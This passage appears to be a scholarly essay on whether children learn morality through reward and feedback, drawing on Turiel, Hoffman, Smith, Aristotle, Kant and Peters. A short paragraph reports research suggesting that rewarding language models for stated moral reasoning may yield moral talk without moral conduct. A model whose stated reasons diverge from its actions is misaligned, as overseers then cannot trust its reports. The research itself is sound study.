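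The same children did rate hitting as worse than wearing pyjamas, but a reward theorist can easily explain this, since adults may scold harder for hitting. A difference in their answers about permission would be harder to explain, but the study found no reliable one. One small study does not outweigh dozens of others, which together show a moderate difference that grows with age. It does suggest that the ability is less secure at four than the older studies implied. Yucel and colleagues also found that four-year-olds thought taking more than one's share was about as bad as wearing pyjamas to school, even when both children had worked equally hard to fetch the chalk. The girl may therefore understand that hitting the boy is wrong some time before she sees keeping the truck as wrong in the same way.

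Whether adults judge a harmful act wrong can also depend on what authorities say about it. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, suspected that Turiel's results depended on playground examples, which researchers had used even with imprisoned murderers. They gave 1,635 adults a wider range of scenarios online, and each participant judged two versions of one scenario. Some pairs differed in when or where the act took place. In six other pairs, an authority had forbidden a harmful act in one version but not in the other.

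| Harmful act | Said it was OK when forbidden | Said it was OK when not forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing a prisoner | 1% | 15% |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a pupil | 5% | 44% |
| Whipping a sailor | 6% | 22% |
| Abusing commandos in training | 9% | 58% |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% |

These figures are a serious problem for the claim that people always judge harmful acts independently of authority. They matter less to the argument about feedback, which requires only that people condemn some acts whatever the authorities say. Even when nobody had forbidden hair-pulling, 86 per cent of participants condemned it. Permission can also change what an act is, since commandos who know that rough treatment is part of their training are in a different position from commandos whose sergeant is defying orders. The exact percentages are hard to interpret because the order in which participants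 saw the two versions affected their answers in most scenarios.

Culture also complicates the distinction. Kelly and colleagues cite a 1987 study of children in traditional Arab villages in Israel, who treated mixed bathing and calling a teacher by his first name much as the children in Turiel's studies treated hitting. Richard Shweder and colleagues found that orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar judged it a grave moral wrong for a son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel replied that these people believed eating the chicken would keep the father's soul from salvation, so they too were condemning harm. In later studies, Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues asked participants directly whether anyone was harmed, and found that people judged some acts wrong regardless of authority even while calling them harmless. The question is still open, according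 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Turiel's reply may well be right about the chicken, but it partly supports the view that adults teach children what is wrong. No child could discover the danger to her grandfather's soul by watching her father eat. Somebody has to tell her about it, and once she believes it, she may think the meal is wrong even if others permit it.

### Do adults correct the two acts in the same way?

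Parents respond differently to different kinds of misbehaviour, even before their children can talk much. *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (Dahl, 2016) reports on visits to 26 Californian families when the youngest child was 14, 19 and 24 months old. Observers recorded 1,861 occasions on which a mother stopped or criticised the child. The child had hurt someone or was about to on 120 of these occasions, was doing something dangerous on 699, and was causing mess or inconvenience on 1,042.

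Mothers were firmest about harm to others. They gave in or compromised in 2.5 per cent of those cases, compared with 10 per cent of cases of mess. If the child became upset, they offered comfort or sympathy in about half the cases of mess but only 8 per cent of the cases of harm. The severity of the possible injury alone does not explain their firmness, because the dangers to the child herself were more serious on average. When mothers gave a reason for objecting to a harmful act, they mentioned the harm to the other person 63 per cent of the time. They almost never mentioned harm to others when explaining their objections to danger or mess.

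Dahl compared harm with danger and mess, not with breaches of convention, so the study does not directly cover table manners. But adults probably do not correct playing with food and biting in the same way. A mother is likely to talk about the floor when she stops a toddler playing with food, and about his sister when she stops him biting her.

This helps the reward account less than it might seem to. If mothers only scolded harder for biting, a learner driven by approval would come to avoid biting more strongly, and might keep avoiding it even after a teacher gave permission. But harsher scolding alone would not give her the reason that children gave in Turiel's studies, that it hurts. "You hurt your sister" does give her that reason, but by telling her how the bite affected her sister. A reward theorist who relies on such remarks is therefore using explanation as well as approval and correction.

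### Can similar corrections teach different lessons?

Even if every frown were identical, the girl could learn from where and when the frowns came. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, the philosopher Shaun Nichols and his co-authors use a statistical idea called the size principle to study how people work out what a rule covers from a few examples. The principle also helps to explain how people learn the meanings of words. If two rules both fit the examples, the narrower rule is more probable, because the broader one would probably have produced other kinds of example by now.

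Suppose the girl is deciding between two rules. The narrow one forbids hitting, pushing, biting and kicking. The broad one also forbids four ways of letting someone get hurt, such as failing to warn them. If she assumes that the violations she hears about are a random sample of what the rule forbids, each forbidden act has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the broad one. Every example of hitting or pushing therefore doubles the odds in favour of the narrow rule. If she began by thinking the two equally likely, the narrow rule has a probability of 0.67 after one example, 0.89 after three and 0.97 after five. She has learned, without being told, that the rule forbids doing harm but not allowing it.

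People in experiments learn rules faster than this. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, note that a single example of someone deliberately causing an outcome was enough for participants to infer that a rule forbade causing it but not allowing it. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people come to expect rules of this kind because most of the rules they learn are like this, though the expectation might instead be innate. Their explanation would partly account for why learners find some rules more natural than others, which is an unexplained assumption in the model of the interpreting learner.

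Similar reasoning could separate hitting from eating with fingers. The girl sees adults object to hitting at nursery, at home, in the park and at her grandmother's. They object to eating with fingers at the nursery table but not at a picnic, and her grandmother eats flatbread with her hands. A sensible learner would conclude that the rule about hitting is general and the rule about fingers is local. Agreement among adults is also informative. In experiments that Ayars and Nichols describe in *Rational learners and metaethics*, people used the degree of consensus about a moral claim to infer whether it was true for everyone or only relative to a group.

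So children could judge the two acts differently even if adults disapproved of both equally strongly, because the pattern of disapproval carries information that a single frown does not. This is a gap in the argument against the reward account. But a rule can apply everywhere and still depend on authority, as a rule about stopping at red lights might if every country had adopted it. To learn from experience that permission makes no difference to hitting, the girl would have to see a teacher permit it and other people still object, and she has probably never seen that. Her belief that hitting is wrong because it hurts lets her reach that conclusion without having seen this, since the teacher's permission would not make it hurt less.

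Turiel thought that children reach this belief largely by themselves. A child who sees another pushed off a swing remembers her own pain, connects it with the victim's, compares what happened with what would have happened without the push, and concludes that people ought not to push. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this leaves much unexplained, including why the child prefers the outcome in which the victim is unhurt and how she gets from "better" to "ought". If other people's distress is unpleasant to her in itself, as James Blair suggested, that would explain the preference, and she could also learn by reward that hitting is bad without any adult's disapproval. The argument from social domain theory is therefore better evidence against the claim that children learn what is wrong only through others' approval than against reward learning in general.

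Nichols had earlier proposed that children learn all their rules from other people, but treat a rule as independent of authority when breaking it arouses a strong emotion. He found that people thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his water before drinking it, even if the host allowed it. The spitting seemed disgusting rather than harmful. But when Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment, 71 per cent of participants thought the spitting negatively affected the other diners, and these participants were more likely to think it wrong even with the host's permission. How easily people felt disgust, measured two weeks earlier, did not predict their answers. The belief that someone suffers seems to matter more here than a bad feeling about the act, so conditioned aversion is less likely to explain the distinction.

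### Explaining the harm

Mothers who talk about the victim are using the method that the psychologist Martin Hoffman thought helped moral development most. Hoffman divided discipline into three kinds. Parents assert power when they smack, threaten, take away a toy or give orders. They withdraw love when they turn away, refuse to speak, or tell the child they do not like her when she behaves like that. They use what Hoffman called induction when they explain what the child's act did to someone else, as in "He's crying because you pushed him."

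When a girl has hurt a boy, a threat or a cold silence from her parent makes her think about what will happen to her. Explaining how she hurt him makes her think about him, and if she feels for him, she has a motive to behave well even when her parent is not in the room. Hoffman thought parents still need to use some pressure, because a child may not listen until an adult makes her stop. But he thought too much pressure leaves her thinking about the adult.

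Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein reported in 1967 that American seventh-graders whose mothers explained more and asserted power less tended to show stronger signs of conscience, such as guilt. The pattern held mainly in middle-class families. *Authority and moral reasons* cites their study among the evidence that children do better when parents both enforce moral rules and involve them in discussion. Since the two often go together, it is hard to tell how much explanation helps by itself.

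In the more recent *Caregivers' everyday moral reasoning predicts young children's aggressive, prosocial, and moral development*, Essler and Paulus (2022) asked 220 mothers of children under four, on nine evenings, what their child had done wrong that day and how they had reacted. Five months later, some of the mothers described their child's behaviour. Mothers who had reasoned more with their children reported less aggression and more sharing and comforting, but not more helping or less defiance.

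The results fit Hoffman's theory but are weak evidence for it. Only 58 to 65 mothers answered the later questions, and the same mothers reported both their own reactions and their children's behaviour. Mothers also reasoned more with older children, and the analysis of later behaviour did not adjust for age, so some children may have shared and comforted more because they were older. Mothers may also explain more to easy-going children and give more orders to fierce ones. Reasoning did not have a clear advantage in every respect, since mothers who gave firm directions more often also reported more sharing later.

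The researchers' categories do not match Hoffman's either. A statistical analysis grouped "That hurts!" with "No!" and "Give that back!" as a directive response, although pointing out the pain is the central part of induction. "You are not allowed to do that!" counted as reasoning. A better test would randomly assign parents to explain the harm, state the rule or simply object, and then measure how their children behaved when nobody was watching.

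In reinforcement learning terms, power assertion and love withdrawal change what the girl can expect for herself, whereas an explanation describes a consequence for someone else. The explanation can change her conduct only if she already cares about that consequence. A child who felt nothing for the boy would learn from "You hurt him" that pushing is an effective way to hurt people.

### Praise and praiseworthiness

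Suppose the boy tidies away the bricks, and the teacher, who was not looking, thanks the girl. If the girl simply wants praise, this should please her as much as praise she had earned. Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, held that no sensible person would be satisfied with it. Anyone who praises us for something we did not do "applauds not us, but another person". Smith thought such praise ought even to hurt, because it reminds us of what we should have been and are not. He compares it to complimenting the complexion of a woman who wears make-up. He also thought that someone who has done well can take real comfort in deserving praise, even if nobody will ever give it.

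Smith concluded that people want praise and also want to be praiseworthy, meaning the kind of person it would be right to praise even if nobody did. The love of praise alone would make people want only to seem fit for society, so they would fake virtue and hide their vices. A girl who wanted only praise would accept the thanks for the bricks, but one who wanted to be praiseworthy would say that the boy had done it.

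Smith did not think the two desires were easy to tell apart, even in oneself. Someone who went to court only to learn whether he was in the right would never bribe the judges, since a bought verdict would tell him nothing. But people usually want to win as well, so some do bribe them. Smith also noticed that praise matters more to people who are unsure of their own merit. The mathematicians he knew could check their proofs and hardly cared how the public received them, while poets, who could never be certain of their work, suffered terribly from bad reviews. This fits the view that praise works partly as information, and suggests that the girl should need the teacher's opinion less as she becomes better at judging her own conduct.

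Smith relies on observation, not experiment. He admits that many vain people enjoy applause they have not earned, and that false accusations hurt even the wise. His claim is about what a morally well-formed person is like, so the question is whether the reward account can describe such a person.

To do so, it must first make the girl's reward depend on what she actually did. In the update rule, r is whatever reward she receives, and she is thanked for the bricks whether she earned it or not. The theory of imagined approval can tie the reward to her conduct if the girl imagines a teacher who saw everything. Smith comes close to this. His good man enjoys the admiration people would feel if they knew the truth, and judges himself as a well-informed and impartial spectator would.

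The imagined judge has to be both well informed and impartial. A doting grandmother might see the girl grab the truck and still approve. Possibly no one in the girl's real audience is impartial, so she cannot form the judge just by remembering the people who have praised her.

The girl's inner judge also needs a standard. A reward theorist could say that an act is praiseworthy if informed and impartial people in her community would praise it, but then a skilful thief would deserve praise in a community that admires clever theft. Smith suggests that we want to be what we ourselves approve of in other people. For example, the girl dislikes it when an older child pushes the boy, and later she sees that she has done the same. To explain this, the reward account has to allow that she can approve and disapprove of acts that bring her neither praise nor blame, and that she then finds her own verdict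 on herself rewarding or painful. The children who told Turiel's interviewers that a push would be wrong in a distant school, even if the teacher there allowed it, seem able to make such judgements. If the girl had learned all her standards from adults' approval, she could correct the teacher about who tidied the bricks, but not about what deserves praise.

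## Virtue and acting for the right reasons

A girl who wants to deserve praise needs some idea of what makes a person deserve it. Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, thought that doing the right thing was not enough, and that it also mattered what the person knew, why she did it, and whether it came from a settled character. If he was right, a teacher who has got a whole class to tidy up does not yet know whether any of the children are better people.

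### Becoming just by doing just acts

Aristotle starts from a claim that seems to support the reward account. He argues in Book II that people are not just or brave by nature, but are naturally able to become so. Throwing a stone into the air ten thousand times will never teach it to rise, but people can acquire virtues as they acquire crafts. They learn to build by building and to play the lyre by playing it, and they become just by doing just acts.

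This process is habituation, the acquiring of character by repeatedly acting and feeling in a certain way. The feeling matters as much as the acting. A soldier in danger gets used to feeling confident or afraid, as well as to standing his ground or running. Repetition is not enough, because playing the lyre produces both good and bad lyre players, so pupils need teachers. By the same reasoning, a girl who shares grudgingly every day may be getting used to doing it grudgingly.

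There is an obvious objection. If people become just by doing just acts, then anyone who does them seems to be just already. Aristotle replies with an example from grammar. A child may write a correct sentence by luck, or because someone told her what to write, but she is a grammarian only when she writes it from her own knowledge of grammar. Virtue demands more than that. A good table is good whatever the carpenter was thinking, whereas someone who does a just act does it justly only if she meets three conditions:

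1. She knows what she is doing.
2. She chooses the act, and chooses it for its own sake.
3. She acts from a firm and unchangeable character.

Aristotle says that knowledge counts for little in virtue, though it is the only condition that matters in the crafts. The other two conditions for virtue, choosing acts for their own sake and acting from a firm character, count for everything, and people come to meet them by often doing just acts.

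In *Aristotle on learning to be good* (1980), Myles Burnyeat takes Aristotle's second condition to mean choosing acts for what they are, which is just, brave and so on, and in every case noble. The boy's long wait makes it fair to give him a turn, so a girl who shares because he has been waiting is responding to what makes the act just. This is true even though she may seem to share for his sake and not for the sake of sharing, and even if she never thinks of the word "just". The condition excludes sharing as a means to something else. In *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue* (2002), Howard Curzer gives examples of people who do virtuous acts because they are fashionable or useful.

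### Doing right with a pang

Aristotle calls doing the right thing against contrary desires "continence", and he ranks it below virtue. He takes the pleasure or pain that follows an act as a sign of the person's character. If two people turn down a second helping, one gladly and the other resentfully, only the first is temperate.

The update rule can show roughly what the difference might be. Suppose sharing a toy truck is worth 0.7 to each of two girls. Keeping the truck is worth 0.6 to the first girl and nothing to the second while a boy is waiting for it. Both share every time, but the first gives up something she badly wants, and she would keep a shinier truck if keeping it were worth 0.8 to her. Praise for sharing raises the value of sharing but doesn't change the value of keeping the truck. A teacher who only praises would therefore tend to produce children like the first girl. To produce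 children like the second, something has to lower the value of keeping the truck, such as being corrected or learning something about the boy.

The comparison is only rough, because Aristotle's continent person has desires that conflict with her considered judgement, and a single scale of value cannot represent that judgement separately from the desires.

Many people would rank the two girls the other way round, because the first had to make an effort. Aristotle says that success is better when it is harder. The philosopher Philippa Foot suggested in 1978 that whether difficulty makes an act more virtuous depends on where the difficulty comes from. A girl who has waited all week for the truck and then gives it up shows more generosity than a girl who was bored with it, because her situation made sharing hard. If she finds it hard because she cannot bear to see another child enjoying himself,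 the difficulty comes from her character and counts against her. So a pang is not always a flaw. Aristotle partly agrees, since he expects brave people to mind being wounded.

### Learning to enjoy it

Burnyeat's account of how sharing toy trucks could give a child a liking for fairness depends on a distinction between knowing that an act is just and understanding why it is. At first, adults have to tell the child which acts are just. But a girl who has merely heard that sharing is just, and believes it, has learned only what adults say. If they also guide her into sharing, she can discover for herself that they were right by coming to enjoy sharing as a just thing to do. Burnyeat thinks that only then has she made the judgement her own. Later, with practical wisdom, she also understands why sharing is just, and she is not fully virtuous until then.

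A reward theorist will find this familiar, since the girl acts, feels pleasure and acts that way again. But the pleasure Burnyeat has in mind depends on how she sees the act, unlike the taste of a biscuit given as a reward. If she found out that the boy had pushed in front of a smaller child, giving him the truck would no longer please her in the same way. It seems that she must already care somewhat about fairness before she can learn anything from this pleasure.

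According to a review of Marta Jimenez's *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good*, John Cooper and Sarah Broadie made that objection, arguing that on Aristotle's own view, learners cannot take pleasure in virtuous acts until they love what is noble. The objection has led to several accounts of where this love comes from, which differ greatly in how large a role feedback plays.

Jimenez accepts that the learner must care about the noble from the start, and thinks that learners do. In *Aristotle on Becoming Virtuous by Doing Virtuous Actions* (2016), she argues that proper habituation means doing virtuous acts with the right motive before one has a virtuous character. Her later book adds that children do this only occasionally and imperfectly, and that they can do it at all because of an inborn tendency that upbringing strengthens. She denies that reinforcement could instil the motive.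 If a girl began by sharing for treats and ended by sharing because it was noble, the treats would not explain the change. Jimenez thinks that shame guides the learner by making her care what her acts reveal about her and what decent people think of them. Like Smith's praiseworthy person, the learner wants to deserve esteem and not just to have it.

The same review objects that Aristotle says nature makes us able to receive the virtues, but does not suggest that it starts us in the right direction. Rachel Singpurwalla (2022), in another review of *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good*, finds the inborn tendency plausible but doubts that shame supplies it. She proposes that a child first wants approval and wants to deserve it, which leads the child to think about what deserves approval. As the child keeps doing acts that deserve it, the child's developing reason begins to enjoy what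 is fitting or well proportioned in them, until approval is no longer needed. Of all these accounts, Singpurwalla's gives approval the most natural place, since the desire for it starts the process, though the child's own reason still has to see what is good in the act.

Hampson (2020), in *The Learner's Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle*, rejects the demand that the learner start with a virtuous motive. Hampson argues that practice can transform motives, because a person can discover something in performing an act that she would not discover by watching others. For example, a girl at nursery may hand a boy a toy truck to get a smile from the teacher. She is then facing the boy when he takes it, and what she discovers then may change why she shares next time.

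Curzer thinks pain does more than pleasure to make people good. Learners often dislike doing the right thing, so enjoyment can hardly keep them at it. On his reading, fear of punishment gives way to shame at doing wrong, and then to regret. Fear of punishment is close to the reward account, but regret is further from it, because a girl can regret grabbing something even if nobody saw her.

### The honest shopkeeper

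In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who serves his customers honestly, charging everyone, even a child, the same price. But a busy shopkeeper has good business reasons not to overcharge, so his prices alone do not show that he is honest on principle.

Cases like this support what is probably the main philosophical argument against the reward account:

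1. A virtuous person chooses good acts for their own sake.
2. Shaping responds only to conduct.
3. The same conduct can come from different motives.
4. So shaping cannot secure virtue.

Suppose the shopkeeper has two apprentices. One thinks it unfair to cheat a child, and the other worries about losing customers. Both give the right change, and the shopkeeper praises them equally. If the first grows up honest and the second merely prudent, equal praise for equal conduct cannot explain the difference.

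The praise may still have contributed. Two seeds may get the same rain and grow into different plants, but neither would have grown without it. The argument shows at most that shaping does not guarantee virtue, and no kind of upbringing does, including Aristotle's. To refute the reward account, a critic has to add that something other than feedback turns good conduct into virtue. Hampson's reading of Aristotle, in which the learner discovers something in the act itself, would supply that claim.

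Kant and Aristotle would also disagree about which motive is right. Kant says that a person who helps others because he enjoys making them happy deserves praise and encouragement, but that his act has no moral worth, because he acts from inclination rather than duty. He might say the same about a girl who shares because she likes the boy. Aristotle would want her to enjoy sharing. The argument does not depend on settling this dispute, because both philosophers agree that someone who is good only for profit or praise has the wrong motive.

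A critic could reject the first premise and say that only conduct matters, because the child in the shop just needs the right change. John Stuart Mill held that a person's motive makes no difference to whether the act is right, but a great deal of difference to the worth of the person. Since moral formation is about forming persons, even Mill has some reason to accept the premise.

Timothy Pawl (2023), in *The Psychology of Habit Formation and Christian Moral Wisdom on Virtue Formation*, gives an example of why people care about motives. A man nurses his sick partner back to health, either because he loves her or largely because he wants to go on benefiting from her trust fund. She gets the same care either way, but it means much more to her if he does it from love. Most people in her position would want to know his motive even if they were going to die tomorrow and knew he would stay until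 then, so their concern isn't only that he might leave when the money runs out.

### What a teacher can respond to

The second premise is false of teachers. A nursery teacher hears the girl's tone when she says "your turn", and sees whether she then watches the boy happily or glares at him. The teacher can also ask why she gave him the truck. If the girl says "because he was sad", the teacher can praise her for noticing, which draws attention to the boy rather than the rule. Teachers who follow Aristotle's advice to treat pleasure and pain as signs of character look for this sort of evidence.

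But tones, faces and answers are also observable behavior, and a child can produce any of them for effect. Most parents have heard a child apologize in the right tone without being sorry. The premise therefore survives in a weaker form, that feedback can respond only to what is observable. A teacher who rewards good reasons may end up with students who have learned to give good reasons but don't act on them.

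How much this matters depends on how hard it is to pretend. A girl can look pleased to share for five minutes while the teacher is watching. Keeping that up for a year, even when she is tired or someone asks without warning, would be exhausting, and she might find it easier to become someone who is pleased to share. Parents can judge this better than teachers because they also see the child at breakfast and when she is ill.

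Singh's *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* compared rewarding language models for moral actions with rewarding them for moral reasoning, as graded by another model. Singh then gave the trained models moral choices, with instructions that pushed them to choose badly. In the largest model, the two kinds of reward worked about equally well. The pressure worsened its choices by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 after either kind of training, compared with 0.16 without training. However, both kinds also lowered its score on a separate test of moral judgement by about 11 percentage points. The grader gave almost all of a much smaller model's answers the same mark, and Singh suggests that the training may have produced moral language without moral conduct. Rewarding reasoning is an attempt to meet Aristotle's second condition, but the reward can depend only on the reasons a model states.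 Resisting pressure is closer to his third condition, firmness.

### Motives that show themselves

The third premise is true of single acts, but it is less plausible for a whole life. A shopkeeper who is honest for profit and one who is honest on principle will behave differently when a tourist who is leaving that night hands over a large banknote and does not wait for the change. If two motives lead to different conduct in one situation out of ten, the chance that they lead to the same conduct in all of 20 randomly chosen situations is 12 per cent, and for 50 situations it is about half of one per cent. An observer who watches for long enough should be able to tell the two shopkeepers apart. She could then reward them differently, and her feedback on their conduct would also reach their motives.

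A teacher sees a biased sample of a pupil's conduct. A girl who wants only approval acts differently from a fair-minded girl mainly when she thinks nobody will find out, and usually nobody is there to respond when she does. The teacher could watch her for years without seeing it happen. In Plato's *Republic*, a shepherd whose work had presumably satisfied his employers finds a ring that makes him invisible, and uses it to seduce the queen and take the throne.

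Adults can get around this by coming back early or hearing from other children, and a suspicious owner can send someone into the shop posing as a tourist. These methods catch careless children and shopkeepers, but more careful ones learn that they can never be sure they are alone. That lesson may improve their conduct without improving their motives.

Fairness and approval can conflict openly, so some revealing situations do happen in front of the teacher. When the girl says that it was the boy who tidied the bricks, she gives up praise that she could have kept, which is good evidence about her motive. The teacher may be right to praise her warmly for owning up, but owning up then becomes another way to earn praise, so it will be weaker evidence the next time.

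A defender of the third premise can also point to changes that never appear in conduct. In Iris Murdoch's example, a woman comes to see her daughter-in-law more justly while behaving as politely as before. If such changes matter morally, an observer who watched all of her conduct would still miss something morally important.

Ghasemi and Crowley propose testing artificial agents by changing their incentives or partners, to expose differences of this kind. They treat virtue as a stable disposition of the learner's policy. One method they discuss penalises a learner for departing from a template of virtuous behaviour. In a simple game, a heavier penalty brought the learner's rate of honest actions closer to the template's. This addresses Aristotle's condition of firmness, but a learner that stays close to a template may not be choosing honesty for its own sake. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating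 Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, addresses something closer to the condition of knowledge. When Dargasz's agent ignores a person who has fallen into a river, a judge tells it that the person's danger was a reason for a rescue, and the agent adds a rule linking the danger to the rescue.

### Outgrowing the reward

A girl may have learned to share because her teacher smiled, and now share because the boy is waiting. Critics of reward sometimes assume too quickly that how she learned to share explains why she shares now. Pawl imagines a man who starts seeing a woman for her money and her backstage passes, and later tells her truthfully that he has come to love her for herself. His first motive was poor, but it is no longer his motive.

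Pawl asks how such a change could happen, because two bodies of advice seem to conflict. According to psychologists, a habit needs a stable cue, an activity and a reward. The psychologist Wendy Wood says that without at least a small reward, the habit will not become automatic. The most effective rewards are immediate, unexpected and part of the activity itself. But Christian writers on virtue have warned for centuries against acting for rewards. In the sixteenth century, Lorenzo Scupoli wanted people to do everything solely to please God, and Louis of Granada wrote that good deeds done from self-interest are like smoke in God's eyes. Someone who accepts both kinds of advice seems to be stuck. To form the habit of giving to the poor, she should make sure she enjoys it, but if she gives for the enjoyment, she is forming the wrong habit.

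One might reply that the enjoyment can be a by-product. A father may enjoy feeding his family without doing it for the enjoyment. Pawl agrees but thinks this does not help someone who has read the psychology and is deliberately arranging her own rewards.

Small children are in a better position than Pawl's reader because someone else arranges their rewards. The teacher can plan to smile without the girl planning to get a smile. This works only if the teacher does not announce the reward. Surprise prizes, for instance, did not reduce preschoolers' interest in drawing.

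Pawl's own solution has two stages. While a person is acquiring a habit, she may act for rewards, and Pawl notes that God in the Bible promises the Israelites good crops and full barns for their obedience. Once she has the habit, she should refine it by purifying her motive. She can do this without losing the habit because established habits don't depend on reward. Psychologists have found that people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema keep eating it even when it is stale. For the same reason, a person who began to pray for comfort may keep praying when the comfort goes. Pawl connects this with what St John of the Cross called the dark night of the soul, in which a believer loses all sense of God's presence. One of John's translators compares God at this point to a mother weaning her child.

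Because habits can become insensitive to reward, conduct that began with rewards need not always depend on them. But this insensitivity does not provide the motive Aristotle wanted. Someone who eats stale popcorn out of habit is not eating it for its own sake, and is hardly eating it for any reason. The difference between a habit and a virtue appears when the act no longer has a point. Suppose that on some days the teacher no longer smiles when the girl offers the truck, and that on other days the teacher still smiles but the boy has gone off to paint and does not want it.

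| Why the girl offers the truck | No smile, but the boy wants it | A smile, but the boy does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the smile | She stops | She goes on |
| She has a fixed habit | She goes on | She goes on |
| She wants him to have a turn | She goes on | She stops |

The teacher's smile doesn't influence the second girl or the third, but only the third responds to the boy. The second might follow him to the painting table and push a truck at him.

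Pawl's idea of habit is more flexible than this, and could be nearer to virtue. He distinguishes habits of starting to do something from habits of carrying it out. A person may respond gently to a rude remark by habit and still have to think about what would be gentle in this case. The girl could have a habit of attending to who is waiting, which would lead her to leave the boy to his painting. But such a habit already includes an interest in what other people want, and she may not have gained that interest from being rewarded for offering trucks.

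His second stage also depends on more than insensitivity. Pawl says that a habit is especially likely to survive the loss of its first reward if a better good replaces that reward, as when the man comes to love the woman more than her backstage passes. Insensitivity can explain why he keeps visiting in the meantime, but not why he begins to love her. Insensitivity may not even keep a child helping for very long. The toddlers who had been given cubes helped less often as soon as the cubes stopped, although five acts of helping are too few to make a habit. If a teacher stops praising a girl who has not yet found anything else to like about sharing, she has only the habit to keep her sharing, and even Railton expected his cellar-switch habit to fade within weeks.

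## Habit and independent judgement in moral education

Parents train children in good habits long before the children can think about morality for themselves. The British philosopher R. S. Peters asked how such training could ever lead to independent thought. In an essay of 1963, he wrote that children must enter the palace of reason through the courtyard of habit, and he called the difficulty the paradox of moral education. It consists of four claims:

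1. Habituation is unthinking, and adults impose it on the child.
2. A fully virtuous person reflects on what she does and acts from motives of her own.
3. An unthinking, imposed process cannot produce reflection and inner motivation.
4. People become virtuous through habituation.

Each claim is plausible, but they cannot all be true. If the first three are right, habituation never makes anyone fully virtuous.

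The philosopher Kristján Kristjánsson raised the problem in a 2007 book on Aristotle and education. According to Vigani (2024) in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, he describes adults turning children into "walking bundles of habit" before educating their intellects, by which time the children may have lost the ability to reflect critically. But he also writes that "feelings can be properly thoughtful, just as thoughts can be properly felt" (quoted in D'Olimpio, 2019, *Moral education within the social contract*). He agrees that habituation helps children discern what matters in a situation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that habituation is unthinking.

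The paradox is a particular problem for the reward account, because smiles and frowns come from outside the child and can change her conduct without making her think. A strict behaviourist could avoid it by denying that virtue needs reflection. Most philosophers of education accept that it does and question one of the paradox's other claims.

### Learning to say "please"

Vigani argues that habituation need not be unthinking. Her example is the habit of saying "please" and "thank you", which she chose because it looks as mindless as any good habit could be.

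Before a girl can talk, her parents say "please" in front of her, and she may copy them now and then. When she starts talking and demands juice, her father repeats the request with "please" added and has her say it that way. He doesn't explain why, since an 18-month-old would not be interested, just as he might correct her grammar without giving a grammar lesson. Once she knows that people expect the word, he prompts her instead of correcting her. At first he asks, "What do you say?" Later he only clears his throat, raises an eyebrow or acts as though he has not heard. Eventually she says "please" out of habit, before he can prompt her.

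A raised eyebrow shows the girl that something is missing but not what, so she has to find the mistake and correct it herself. The prompts also train her attention. When her father waits for a "thank you", he turns her attention back to the person who handed her the toy. Afterwards he might ask whether she saw how pleased Grandma was.

Vigani compares this with sport. Expert cricket batters can tell a good deal about where the ball will bounce before it leaves the bowler's hand, because they have learned to watch the bowler's stride and release. Baseball players at Duke University train by watching pitches in virtual reality and calling each one a ball or a strike. After each correct call, the simulation cuts off earlier in the pitch, so they must pick up the cues sooner. This training is close to shaping in the strict sense, like Skinner's rising line on the wall. It is good evidence that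 feedback can train perception as well as conduct, at least where the trainers already know the right answer.

According to Vigani, parents often use sticker charts for potty training but teach these words without external rewards. She approves of leaving rewards out, and cites the experiment in which rewarding toddlers with cubes made them less helpful. Parents do praise good manners, but usually with a nod, or a quiet remark once they are home. Vigani thinks a child learns from such praise that she is getting better at something, and so can take pride in it. A reminder may make the child a little ashamed of falling short of what people she loves expect, and later of what she expects of herself.

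The process probably does contain external rewards. A father who ignores "juice" but responds to "juice, please" makes the juice depend on the word "please", and a simple reward learner would soon say it. "Thank you" fits Vigani's argument better, because the girl usually has what she wanted by the time she says it.

Vigani bases her description on what parents commonly attempt, and she does not claim that most of them succeed. She also cites no comparison between children who learned the words this way and children whose parents bribed or scolded them into saying them. She accepts that coercion or mindless conditioning could produce the same polite speech. Her example refutes the claim that habituation must be unthinking, but how often it is unthinking in real families remains an open question.

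### Whether habits must come before reasons

Howard Curzer sharply distinguishes habituation from teaching. Aristotle compared a student's soul to soil that habit must prepare for argument. Because farmers prepare the ground before they sow, Curzer concludes that habituation must come before teaching. On his reading, an adult who tells a child "this is the fair thing to do" is teaching her rather than habituating her.

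Kristjánsson took Curzer to mean that habituation is mechanical, but Vigani thinks this is a misreading. Curzer says that an adult can prevent a learner from acting wrongly and let her discover the right act. Suppose a nursery teacher silently returns the truck to the boy every time the girl grabs it. The girl may try asking for it, offering a swap or waiting, and find out which of these works. She has had to think, without being told what is right. On this view habituation only prepares people for virtue, and teaching has to complete it.

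Vigani replies that habituation and teaching cannot be so separate. Aristotle expected habituation to continue into adulthood, so any teaching must happen alongside it. He also thought learners needed teachers, whereas mindless drill would need only enforcers. And Curzer's own test of whether a child is ready for argument is whether she can feel shame, which children can do by about three, when most of their habits are still unsettled. So at four, the girl is ready for both habituation and argument. A teacher who hands back the truck and says "he's been waiting" is correcting her and giving her a reason at the same time.

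Vigani also disputes Curzer's claim that learners start from fear of punishment. Vigani argues that Aristotle prescribed punishment for people whom good habits had failed to prepare, and that children imitate those they love so readily that adults have little need to frighten them. Reading Aristotle more closely cannot settle the whole disagreement, because it is also about what children need.

### The ties that make learning possible

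Peters said that the paradox was ultimately a question about how children develop, which philosophy alone could not answer. Curren (2013), in *Motivational Dimensions of Moral Learning*, partly agrees. He thinks much of the difficulty disappears once philosophers stop picturing habituation as mechanical repetition. The philosopher Nancy Sherman, for instance, describes it as coaching, in which an adult and a child talk about what they see and feel.

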